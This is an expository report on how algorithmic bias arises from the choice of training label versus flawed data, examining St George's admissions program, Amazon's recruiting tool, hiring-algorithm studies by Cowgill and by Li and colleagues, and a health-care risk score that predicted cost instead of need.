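Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system", which is what an accurate copy would do. A program that copies a panel estimates the chance that the panel would select an applicant, while one that predicts merit estimates the chance that the applicant would do well, for example by passing the final examinations. The two may look identical from the outside, because both can read the same form and return a score.

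Ranking applicants by their chance of being selected by the panel gives the same order as ranking them by merit only if that chance depends on merit alone and rises with it. Suppose the panel would interview an applicant with a European name 60% of the time and another applicant 45%. A program that copies the panel ranks the first applicant higher, even if that applicant has an 80% chance of qualifying as a doctor and the second has an 85% chance.

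Assessors get tired and disagree with each other, and a fixed rule fitted to many of their decisions averages out these random differences, so Franglen's hope for greater consistency was reasonable. But the program also applied the assessors' shared prejudices to every form it read. Cato Unbound's *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms* (2017) uses St George's to argue that algorithms do not make things fair and instead "embed historical practices and patterns". That is certainly true of a program whose author tuned it to match past practice. Whether it is true of every program that learns from biased decisions is an empirical question, and some evidence from hiring suggests it is not.

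Copying the panel's decisions is also much easier than predicting merit. The panel graded every applicant, so Franglen had a complete set of labels within one admissions season. To predict merit, he would have had to wait years for exam results, and he would have had them only for the students the school admitted (the selective labels problem).

The choice of goal also determines what counts as a mistake. Deleting the penalties for women and for non-European names would have made the program a slightly worse copy of the panel, and so an error by the 1979 test. The deletion is an improvement only if the goal is something other than matching the panel. Franglen's reply to the internal review was correct that the rules came from past admissions, and that fully justifies them if the goal is to copy the panel.

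The goal as written matched what Franglen and the administrators wanted. They wanted a program that chose as the panel did, and they got one. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the program was directly aligned but socially misaligned, since Parliament had outlawed what the panel was doing. Staff who never looked inside the program may have wanted the panel's judgement of academic ability without its prejudices, in which case the goal as written was wrong for them too. The school withdrew the program and revised its procedures, which changed the goal. There was no data to correct, because the gradings accurately recorded the panel's decisions.

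### Amazon's recruiting engine

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is much more famous than the program at St George's, but there is less evidence about it. No public body investigated it the way the Commission investigated the school. Later accounts rely on a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which drew on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

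The work began in 2014, and the Edinburgh team grew to about a dozen people. They wanted software that could crawl the web and find people worth recruiting. One of Dastin's sources said Amazon wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the top five, whom the company would then hire. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars, like products on Amazon's website.

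Amazon trained the models on résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two unnamed women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that were common among IT applicants, such as writing various kinds of code. This is unsurprising, since a skill that nearly everyone lists does not help to tell candidates apart. But the tool also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

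Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms it had found, but the sources said the models might still sort people in other discriminatory ways. Because of problems with the underlying data, the tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It kept a "much-watered down version" for chores such as removing duplicate profiles.

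Retellings often simplify this history. Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, writes that Amazon dropped the project after a year, when it became clear that the tool discriminated. In Dastin's account, the company noticed the problem in 2015 and the team carried on for perhaps another year or more. Meyer (2018), in *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, writes that the team concluded it was impossible to stop the tool from discriminating in new ways. Dastin's sources said only that there was no guarantee it would not. The bias may not have been what ended the project, since a tool that recommends people almost at random is not worth keeping even if it treats men and women alike.

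It is also unclear whether anyone missed out on a job because of the tool, and there is no estimate comparable to the Commission's figure of 60 applicants a year. Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied solely on them, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. Both statements can be true if looking at the recommendations does not count as using the tool to evaluate candidates.

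### A sound goal or a wrong target

Dastin does not say what label the models learned to predict, what loss the trainer minimised, or how often the models were wrong. The label might have been whether Amazon hired the person, a recruiter's rating, or a manager's later assessment. There might also have been no such label, only a set of résumés for the models to match. The stars could be ratings that the models learned from or a way of displaying a score.

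This allows two readings. In the first, Amazon had a sound goal, finding talented people, but bad data kept the tool from achieving it. Meyer tells the story this way, as an example of a system reinforcing the biases in its data, and Korinek and Balwit would presumably call it an implementation failure. In the second, the tool had the wrong target from the start. Goodman argues that software asked to find résumés like those in a training set is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

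Goodman describes the training data as the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers, whereas Dastin describes them as résumés submitted to the company, which would include those of rejected applicants. Goodman cites Dastin's Reuters report and claims no inside knowledge, so her version is better read as an interpretation than as independent evidence.

A model does not learn to mark women down just because most of the résumés came from men, so this usual explanation is not enough for either reading. Consider an invented company that had 10,000 past applicants, 8,000 men and 2,000 women, and hired 10% of each group. The word "women's" appeared on the résumés of 200 of the women and none of the men, and 20 of those 200 women were hired. If the label is "was hired", the word makes no difference, because the people who used it were hired at the same rate as everyone else. Three other things could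 teach a model to mark women down.

- **Biased decisions.** If the company had hired only 5% of the women, then 5% of the people who used the word would have been hired, against 9% of applicants overall. The model would learn to penalise it.
- **A target of resemblance.** Suppose the company hired fairly but asks the model to find people on the web who look like its past hires. Half the people on the web are women, so the word appears on 5% of their résumés, but on only 2% of those of past hires (20 out of 1,000). The model will treat the word as evidence against a candidate. The same happens if it looks for people who resemble past applicants, since the word appears on 2% of their résumés too.
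- **Small numbers.** Amazon divided its work among 500 models, so some of them may have seen a given word only rarely. If 20 past applicants used it and each had a 10% chance of being hired, there is a 12% chance that none of them was, and the model would learn to avoid the word. But there is also a 13% chance that four or more were hired, in which case the model would learn to favour it.

Bias in past selection decisions can count as either an implementation failure or a specification failure, depending on whether the goal is what the company intended or what the label records. Selecting applicants because they resemble past staff is a specification failure on almost any view, since nobody wants that resemblance for its own sake. Having too few records is an implementation failure in data and training, which more records would fix.

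The most useful evidence would be the definition of the label. If the label fairly measured how well people did the job, the goal was sound. If it recorded only who was hired, or if there was no label and the models simply matched past résumés, the target was at least partly wrong. The number of the 500 models that penalised the word "women's" would also help. If the cause was that too few résumés contained the word, some models should have rewarded it by chance, so a penalty in nearly all of them would point to biased decisions or to resemblance. Comparing how often Amazon had hired equally qualified men and women could help separate those two causes. If the rates were equal, resemblance would be the more likely one.

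A measured error rate would settle another part of the question. Franglen could show that his program matched the panel, which ruled out poor copying as the cause of its results. If Amazon's models predicted their label well on résumés they had not seen and still recommended unqualified people, the label was wrong, but if they predicted it badly, the fault was in the implementation. The near-random results suggest bad prediction, since a good copy of Amazon's recruiters would rarely have recommended people those recruiters considered unqualified. However, a model trained to find people resembling past *applicants* could have predicted its label perfectly and still recommended unqualified people, because many applicants for any job are unqualified. On balance, an implementation failure of some kind seems likely, given that Dastin's sources blamed the data for the poor recommendations, but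 the same fault did not necessarily produce the penalty on "women's".

The AI Incident Database's *Amazon's Experimental Hiring Tool Allegedly Displayed Gender Bias in Candidate Rankings* files the case under "Specification", a label that fits both readings, although the word seems to favour the second. One of the classification schemes the database uses defines it as behaviour that "did not align with the true intentions of its designer, operator, etc". The scheme's other options are "Robustness", for failures caused by changes in a system's surroundings or inputs, and "Assurance", for systems that people could not adequately monitor or control. A sound goal ruined by bad training data would therefore also go under "Specification".

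### Why deleting the words did not settle the matter

There are two ways to make a model neutral towards a word, and Dastin does not say which one Amazon's engineers used. They could have set the weight on "women's" to zero and left the rest of the model unchanged. This would change only the scores of people who used the word. In the invented company, nine in ten women did not use it, so any disadvantage they suffered through other terms would remain.

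The engineers could instead have removed the word from the data and retrained the model. Other terms associated with women could then have taken its place, as neighbourhood did for race in Ted's screener.

Each model had about 50,000 terms, so the engineers could not have listed every such word in advance. "Women's" and the name of a women's college are easy to spot, but few people would list "executed" as a masculine term. Like an address, it might also be useful to an employer.

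Checking words one at a time is therefore a poor test. A better test would compare the scores of equally qualified men and women, whatever words they use. Amazon would have needed to know each candidate's sex and to have a measure of qualification that came from neither the tool nor the recruiters it learned from. St George's had lacked information about applicants' race, which is why the Commission wanted a question about it on the form.

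The St George's program was easier to inspect than Amazon's. A person could read its rules and find the one that took off 15 points, and deleting that rule would have removed the penalty for everyone. Franglen's colleagues did find the rules about names, but no one decided to drop them. Amazon's engineers decided to remove such penalties from their program but could not find them all.

Deleting signs of gender also doesn't change what the models were built to select for. If they scored applicants by their resemblance to past applicants or hires, a tool with no trace of gender in it would still have given higher scores to résumés written like theirs. Good candidates with unusual careers, whether men or women, would have been passed over.

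Dastin does not report what label the models were trained to predict, so it is unclear whether the goal as written was the one Amazon wanted. Amazon wanted talented people. A label that fairly measured performance would have matched that goal, but past hiring decisions or mere resemblance to earlier résumés would not. The attempted repair changed how the models treated a few of their inputs, but not the target or, as far as Dastin reports, the records behind it. Amazon later abandoned the project. One source told Dastin that a new team in Edinburgh would try again, "this time with a focus on diversity", which may have meant a different target.

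## Learning from past hiring decisions at two firms

A screener trained on biased decisions may be less biased than those decisions, despite what happened at St George's, if it also learns from later results. Most employers have such results. After a recruiter picks an applicant, other people interview them, and the firm records whether they got the job. If the recruiters underrated some group, its members should do better in interviews than the recruiters expected, and an algorithm could learn from that. But the firm has interview results only for the people its recruiters let through, a problem known as selective labels.

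### Why inconsistent recruiters can help

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, models a recruiter who can send only one of two candidates to an interview. One is more likely to pass, but the recruiter favours the other. The recruiter earns a reward *r* if the chosen candidate passes and a private benefit *b* for choosing the favoured one. A random nudge, *η*, also affects the choice. It has nothing to do with the candidates and might come from the weather or a sports result. If the better candidate passes with probability *p*₁ and the favoured one with probability *p*₀, the recruiter picks the better candidate whenever *rp*₁ + *η* > *rp*₀ + *b*.

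The nudge sometimes outweighs the bias, so the recruiter picks the better candidate a fraction *q* of the time, which Cowgill assumes is at most half. An engineer then trains an algorithm on many such decisions. The records show who got an offer but not who had an interview, so someone the recruiter passed over looks the same as someone who failed the interview. In these records, better candidates get offers at a rate of *qp*₁ and favoured candidates at a rate of (1 − *q*)*p*₀. The algorithm always picks the type with the higher rate.

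Suppose the better candidate passes 60% of interviews and the one the recruiter favours passes 30%. If the recruiter picks the better candidate 40% of the time, the recorded rates of being picked and passing are 24% for the better candidate and 18% for the favoured one. The algorithm then always picks the better candidate, and the overall pass rate rises from 42% to 60%. But if the recruiter picks the better candidate only 20% of the time, the recorded rates are 12% and 24%. The algorithm then always picks the favoured candidate, and the overall pass rate falls from 36% to 30%, because the recruiter at least sometimes picked the better candidate.

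The switch comes at *q* = *p*₀/(*p*₀ + *p*₁), which is one-third in this example. If the pass rates were 90% and 10%, it would come at one-tenth, so less inconsistency is enough for an algorithm to correct a more serious mistake. Some bias remains above the threshold. At *q* = 40%, the algorithm rates the better candidate 1.33 times as highly as the favoured one, although the true ratio is 2. Cowgill shows that the ratio is right only if the recruiter picks at random.

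These results imply that engineers who pick projects by how well a model fits past decisions will tend to avoid those where a model could reduce bias most. An algorithm can fit the decisions of a perfectly consistent recruiter very well, but it will copy the recruiter's bias exactly. Data from an inconsistent recruiter are more useful, though harder to fit. For the same reason, Cowgill (2019) warns in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, an earlier paper that contains only the theory, that labels from experts may be a poor choice if the experts are too consistent. Cowgill advises regulators to look for settings with high bias and low noise.

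The model also works only if interviewers are reasonably fair. If they wrongly failed more than half of the candidates of the better type who deserved to pass, the recorded pass rate for that type would drop below 30%. Since the recruiter picks that type at most half the time, the algorithm would then never come to prefer it, however inconsistent the recruiter was.

### A coin flip for 800 applicants

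Cowgill tested these ideas at a large multinational company that was hiring software engineers in one location. The company had trained an algorithm on four years of applications, counting an application as successful if it led to an offer. The inputs were education, work history, skills and the words on the résumé, generally without names or demographic data. The designers did not correct for the fact that recruiters had chosen whom to interview.

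Over about a year, the algorithm scored some 40,000 applicants and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company randomly selected half of this group to get an interview automatically and sent the other half to the human screeners as usual. Neither the screeners nor the interviewers knew about the experiment, and the database made it look as if a person had chosen every interviewee.

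On their own, the screeners interviewed about 50% of the applicants the algorithm had approved. Automatic interviews raised this to about 80%, and most of the rest had withdrawn. The screeners would have rejected the additional 30%, most often for a lack of qualifications. About 37% of these people passed the interview, or roughly 11 extra offers for every 100 applicants in the automatic group.

According to Cowgill, candidates whom only the algorithm had picked were 14% more likely to pass the interview than those whom both the algorithm and the screeners had picked. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day. Lines of code are a crude measure of a programmer's work, as Cowgill acknowledges, but colleagues at the company review each contribution.

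The gains came from candidates with unusual backgrounds. Cowgill lists women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people without a referral, previous work experience or a job at a competitor. He also reports that, as his model predicts, the largest gains came from candidates whom recruiters had rarely chosen but had judged inconsistently.

The latest available version of the paper is an unfinished draft from March 2020. It has placeholders for some of the comparison figures and no text under the headings for its results on different kinds of candidates and on the role of noise. Cowgill's 2023 curriculum vitae lists it as a working paper, but his 2026 one does not include it among his selected publications, papers under review or work in progress. Random assignment is a strong design for showing that the algorithm found good candidates whom the screeners had missed,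 but the claims that noise explains its success and that particular groups gained rest mainly on summary statements.

The experiment also only added interviews. The company made an offer to everyone who passed, so the new candidates didn't displace anyone, and applicants with low scores still went to the human screeners. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would have happened to applicants the screeners liked but the algorithm scored low.

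Cowgill also points out that an algorithm can give a negative weight to inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants, if the recruiters it replaces penalised them more. By the same logic, the penalty on the word "women's" in Amazon's tool doesn't show whether women would have done worse under the tool than under Amazon's recruiters.

### When the algorithm favours the group held to a higher bar

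The threshold in Cowgill's model exists because the label treats people who were never interviewed as failures. If the engineers knew who had been interviewed and trained only on those people, they would see pass rates of 60% and 30% no matter how rarely the recruiter chose the better candidate. The algorithm would then pick the better candidate even at *q* = 20%.

Training on the selected cases can even reverse the original bias. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) study data in which a label exists only if a biased decision-maker takes a particular action, such as granting an interview. In their baseline model, the more biased the decision-maker is against a group, the more the trained algorithm favours that group, an effect they call bias reversal.

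In an invented example, groups A and B each have 400 applicants whose application forms look the same. Recruiters also read cover letters, which reveal each person's chance of passing an interview but are not in the engineers' database. In each group, 100 people have a 20% chance, 100 have 40%, 100 have 60% and 100 have 80%. The recruiters interview anyone from A with a chance of at least 40%, but require at least 80% for B. They therefore interview 300 people from A, of whom 180 pass, and 100 from B, of whom 80 pass.

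The groups are equally good, with an average chance of 50%. What a model would learn about them depends on the label:

| Label used in training | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, using only people who had an interview | 60% | 80% |
| Passed, counting everyone else as a failure | 45% | 20% |
| Had an interview | 75% | 25% |

Only the label in the top row reverses the bias. The people from B who got through were exceptional, and the model wrongly generalizes from them to the rest of their group. If the recruiters had set B's bar at 60%, the interviewees from B would have passed 70% of the time, so a harsher bar produces a higher score. The other two labels include the recruiters' decision, so the model inherits their bias.

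Reversal also requires the recruiters to know something useful that is missing from the data. If they had turned away people from B at random, those interviewed would have been typical of the group, and the model would have learned the correct rate. The interviewers have to be fair too. If they had wrongly failed 30 of the 80 people from B who deserved to pass, B's recorded rate would have been 50%, below A's. Finally, the recruiters have to choose the stronger members of the group they dislike, which is the opposite of what the threatened manager did in Kleinberg and colleagues' example.

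Rambachan and Roth illustrate their results with a simulation based on New York City's stop-and-frisk records. They show that biased decisions don't necessarily produce an algorithm with the same bias, but an algorithm that reverses the bias is still wrong. In the example above, a model that scores A at 60% and B at 80% will pass over people from A who are just as good as people from B.

### Interviewing people in order to learn

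A hiring algorithm that learns from recruiters' inconsistent decisions ends that inconsistency when it replaces them. If it rejects everyone of a certain kind, the firm will never find out whether the algorithm was wrong about them. One remedy is to have the algorithm choose some candidates partly because the firm knows little about people like them. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this on a Fortune 500 firm's records.

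One firm's data covered 88,666 applications made between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The firm's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, but only 10% of interviews led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires.

Li and colleagues built two models that predict whether the firm would hire an applicant if it interviewed them. They trained both only on applicants who had interviews. They decided against predicting recruiters' choices or counting everyone without an interview as a failure, because doing either would confuse a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision.

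The supervised model uses the outcomes of 2,617 interviews held before 2018 to estimate each new applicant's chance of being hired. It selects the applicants with the highest estimates and never selects anyone in order to learn from the outcome. After every 100 applicants, it adds the outcomes of those it selected to its training data and makes new estimates for the next round.

The exploring model uses a method called upper confidence bound, which scores applicants by an optimistic estimate of their chances. The score is the predicted chance plus *αB*, where *B* is a bonus for uncertainty and *α*, set at 1.96, is its weight. The bonus is *B* = √((*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ*V*⁻¹(*x* − *x̄*)), where *x* lists the applicant's features, *x̄* is the average applicant and *V* measures how much the features vary in the training data. The bonus is large for applicants whose features are rare in the training data.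 It shrinks as examples accumulate, and four times as much data of the same kind would halve it.

Suppose two people apply for one interview slot. Ana has an economics degree and an internship, like hundreds of earlier interviewees, and an estimated 12% chance of being hired. Ben studied theatre and taught himself to program. His estimated chance is 10%, but that is based on very few people. The supervised model picks Ana because her estimate is higher. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty. If that bonus, after multiplying by 1.96, is 2 points for Ana and 8 for Ben, their scores are 14 and 18, and the model picks Ben.

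Ben's result then goes into the training data. After the firm has interviewed enough people like him, their bonus might also fall to 2 points. If they have done well and their estimate has risen to 15%, they score 17 and keep getting interviews, now because of their record. If the estimate has fallen to 7%, they score 9 and the model selects people like Ana again. With the supervised model, the firm might never have learned how people like Ben perform, because that model gave it no reason to interview him.

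When Li and colleagues applied both models to the 2018–2019 applicants, they selected very different people:

| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share hired after an interview | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The supervised model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, even though it was trained on the label that can reverse bias. Reversal depends on recruiters choosing well using hidden information, and Li and colleagues found no sign of that at this firm. The model may have learned that the firm hired fewer Black and Hispanic interviewees, but the data do not show whether the interviewers were right to do so.

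The exploring model's estimated yield was 5 percentage points below the supervised model's, which may be because it tried less familiar candidates. Both yields were far above the recruiters' 10%, but they are estimates, since many of the people the models selected never had an interview.

### Estimating results for interviews that never happened

Li and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes in three ways. The simplest was to look only at applicants who had interviews. They estimated how much the recruiters would have liked each one and compared this with the models' scores. When the recruiters' ranking and the supervised model's disagreed about whom to select, the firm had hired 5–8% of the people the recruiters' ranking preferred and 17–20% of those the model preferred. But this comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, because their main contribution might have been to reject hopeless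 candidates before the interview, and it leaves those candidates out.

To cover all applicants, they gave more weight to the outcomes of people who had been unlikely to get an interview. If recruiters interviewed one in ten applicants with a certain profile, and a model would have interviewed all of them, each known outcome for that profile counts ten times. This method produced the yields of 10%, 32% and 27%. It works only if recruiters did not use information missing from the data to pick the better applicants within each profile. That is plausible here, because recruiters never met applicants and mostly saw the same standardised fields as the models. They did see some details that the models lacked, such as the name of an applicant's university.

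The last method tests that assumption. The firm assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were much more lenient than others. If screeners could spot hidden quality, the few people chosen by strict ones should have done better in interviews, but they did not. Li and colleagues also looked at applicants who got an interview only because they happened to draw a lenient screener. Among these borderline applicants, the firm more often hired those with high scores from either model. Those with high scores from the exploring model were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while those with high scores from the supervised model were less likely to be.

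Differences between screeners are one kind of noise in Cowgill's theory, and here they serve as a natural experiment. But they provide little evidence about applicants whom even the most lenient screener would have rejected.

Neither model ever ran live, which matters more for the exploring model because it could update only on people whom it selected and the recruiters had also interviewed. If it selected 50 theatre graduates and the firm had interviewed five of them, it could learn only from those five. Its uncertainty about such people, and therefore their bonuses, stayed higher than they would have in real use. This may have inflated the 24.3%, and the share showed no downward trend over the 16 months.

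In simulations where Black applicants' chances of being hired rose steadily, the exploring model detected the change much sooner than the supervised one. When Li and colleagues made a minority group's chances fall instead, the exploring model selected far fewer of its members, so it does not act as a hidden quota. An actual quota did worse in their test. When they required the supervised model's selections to match the make-up of the applicant pool, its yield fell to about 10%. They attribute the drop to timing, because the rule forced the model to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every 100 applications, whether or not that batch contained a strong one. A quota measured over a longer period would presumably reduce the yield less.

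When the exploring model had no data on applicants' race, ethnicity and gender, the Black and Hispanic share of the applicants it selected fell from 24% to 14%, which was still higher than the recruiters' share.

### What "was hired" measures

All these yields measure success by the firm's own decisions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers have discretion over hiring and may be biased, and they interpret their results as showing whether a model can help the firm find people it would want to hire. If interviewers unfairly mark down some group, both models will learn to predict that its members will fail. Exploration would not correct this, because the same interviewers would conduct every additional interview.

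The label "was hired" also depends on the candidate, who can turn down an offer. When Li and colleagues used offers as the label instead, the pattern was similar. Black and Hispanic candidates made up less than 2% of the supervised model's selections and about 15% of the exploring model's.

Job performance would be a better test, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had performance ratings. Among those 296, the people recruiters had been more likely to choose tended to perform slightly worse at work, while the models' scores had either a weak positive relationship with performance or none. Li and colleagues warn that these employees may not be representative, and managers' ratings can be biased too.

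The company Cowgill studied wanted applicants who would pass an interview, but its label also recorded whether a recruiter had given them one, so the goal as written differed slightly from the goal that people wanted. The company didn't change the label or the records, and the algorithm still found good candidates whom the screeners had rejected.

At Li and colleagues' firm, the label matched the firm's own standard for a good hire, whether or not that standard was fair. Switching to the exploring model changed neither the label nor the records, and at the start of 2018 both models made identical predictions. But the exploring model also gave weight to what the firm could learn when it selected candidates to interview, and those interviews later produced new data. If the goal includes everything a system optimises, the switch changed the goal, because the supervised model was designed to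 select the best hires in each round and the firm presumably wanted the best hires over several years. Still, an engineer who checked only the label and the records would have missed this repair, because it required neither cleaner data nor a new definition of merit.

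## A health-care score that predicted cost instead of need

At both of those firms, the label was fairly close to what the employer wanted. The label was much further from the goal in a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the score was racially biased because its makers had trained it to predict how much patients would cost rather than how ill they would be.

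Health systems use the score to help choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems want to give them to the patients who will benefit most. Because they cannot observe that benefit in advance, they assume it will be greatest for the patients with the greatest needs, and developers use future cost as a proxy for need. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

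### Equal costs and unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They had the algorithm's inputs and scores, as well as each patient's later costs and medical records. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

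The main test was calibration. A score *R* is calibrated across race for an outcome *Y* if Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome, or E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]. The score was roughly calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the score was not calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe anaemia at the same score, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses could not fully explain the gap.

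Both results are possible because cost depends on access to care as well as on illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year to treat than White patients. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. A Black patient could therefore be sicker than a White patient but cost the same and get the same score.

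Simple averages would not have revealed the problem. Black patients cost more than White patients overall ($8,442 against $7,540 a year) because they were much sicker, averaging 1.90 active conditions against 1.20. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of patients with scores above the 97th percentile, so if anything they looked over-represented.

To measure the shortfall, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance, so it shows the size of the gap and not what a better score would achieve.

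### Training on other labels

A fairer guide to what a better score could do comes from three new models, which Obermeyer and colleagues trained in the same way on different labels. The table shows what each model captured in the 3% of patients it ranked highest:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
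| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, yet the model still captured almost as much of the avoidable cost.

Total cost was a poor target both for identifying need and for saving money. The programmes exist partly to save money, so health systems may have wanted to predict cost, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the choice was reasonable. But they also report that the programmes mainly prevent medical crises, and increase spending on primary care and help at home. A health system that cared only about its budget would therefore have had reason to predict avoidable cost instead of total cost.

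Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the sample, inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This was a first trial, and the researchers said only that they hoped to bring the improvements into a later version. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*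 points out that the study named neither the algorithm nor its developer, so it is hard for outsiders to find out whether that happened.

Someone also has to decide how much weight an index gives to cost relative to illness. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes for the same patient and describes the trade-off between accuracy and fairness when each outcome has its own loss. A health system can use such a method to see its options, but it still has to choose among them.

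*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that part of the racial gap is not specific to race. The study used synthetic records released by the original researchers and converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. This prediction understated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 conditions more than White patients'. Part of the gap came from patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, whose illness the score understated for both races, because this group contained 49% of the Black patient records and 33% of the White ones. Within the group, the score still understated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'.

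Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their label, which was cost for one and health for the other. Using health instead of cost narrowed the racial gap by 0.47 conditions, leaving a gap of 0.13. The cost model also overstated women's conditions by 0.73 relative to men's, which a check on race alone would have missed. The health model showed no such difference. These figures describe synthetic records and may not match the real patients exactly.

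### Why better cost data would not help

Suppose each chronic condition costs $3,000 a year for patients with good access to care and $2,400 for patients with poor access. A patient with four conditions and good access and a patient with five conditions and poor access would each cost $12,000. A model that predicted cost perfectly would give them the same score. Correcting every billing error would leave both totals at $12,000, and adding a million records would only make the estimate more precise.

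A more accurate cost model could make things worse. A model that uses only the number of conditions, trained on equal numbers of both kinds of patient, would predict $2,700 per condition. It would rank the sicker person first, at $13,500 against $10,800. If engineers add data on past visits, the model can identify patients with poor access. Its cost predictions then improve, but it no longer ranks the sicker person first. The hospital's results are consistent with this. The total-cost model trained on its own patients put fewer Black patients in the top 3% (14.1%) than the commercial score trained on national data (17.7%), though the two models may have differed in other ways.

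A label can also measure the right thing but be recorded incorrectly. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of underdiagnosis among people with poor access to care. Some people who have diabetes will then be marked "no" in a "has diabetes" column. Testing everyone's blood would correct the column, and a model trained on the corrected data would have the right target. Checking the cost column just as carefully would change very little, because insurers did spend less on those patients.

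Health researchers often use the same name for both faults. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls the choice of cost "label bias", a term this report uses for errors in the recorded outcomes. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) distinguish mismeasured proxies from other sources of algorithmic bias and consider the proxies harder to detect.

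The replacement label has recording problems too. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that researchers may know for certain whether patients have a disease only if a doctor chose to test them. Black patients at the hospital had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) despite being sicker, so their records may have missed more illnesses. If so, the true gap in health was larger than the study reported, and a score trained on recorded conditions would still understate Black patients' needs somewhat, though better records would reduce the error.

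### How cost came to stand for need

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a construct, such as need, and its operationalization, which is what someone actually measures. They describe several tests of whether the two match. A measure has content validity if it covers the construct and nothing else. Cost fails this test because it also reflects access to care, which the developers could have noticed before training the model. A measure has predictive validity if it predicts related outcomes that were used in neither the measure nor the model. Obermeyer and colleagues ran this kind of test when they compared the health of patients with equal scores.

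A third test, discriminant validity, is whether the measure is picking up something else. Jacobs and Wallach say that cost fails this test because only 18% of the selected patients were Black, fewer than they would expect given racial disparities in health. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since only 12% of the sample was Black. Jacobs and Wallach also warn that agreement between measures with the same flaw creates false confidence. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, so the comparison could not have shown that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

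*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* expresses less confidence in these tests. It argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the cost label if the developers had said they were measuring the use of health care, which cost measures well, but would have rejected it if they had said they were measuring need. The tests therefore help only after someone has stated what the label is supposed to represent.

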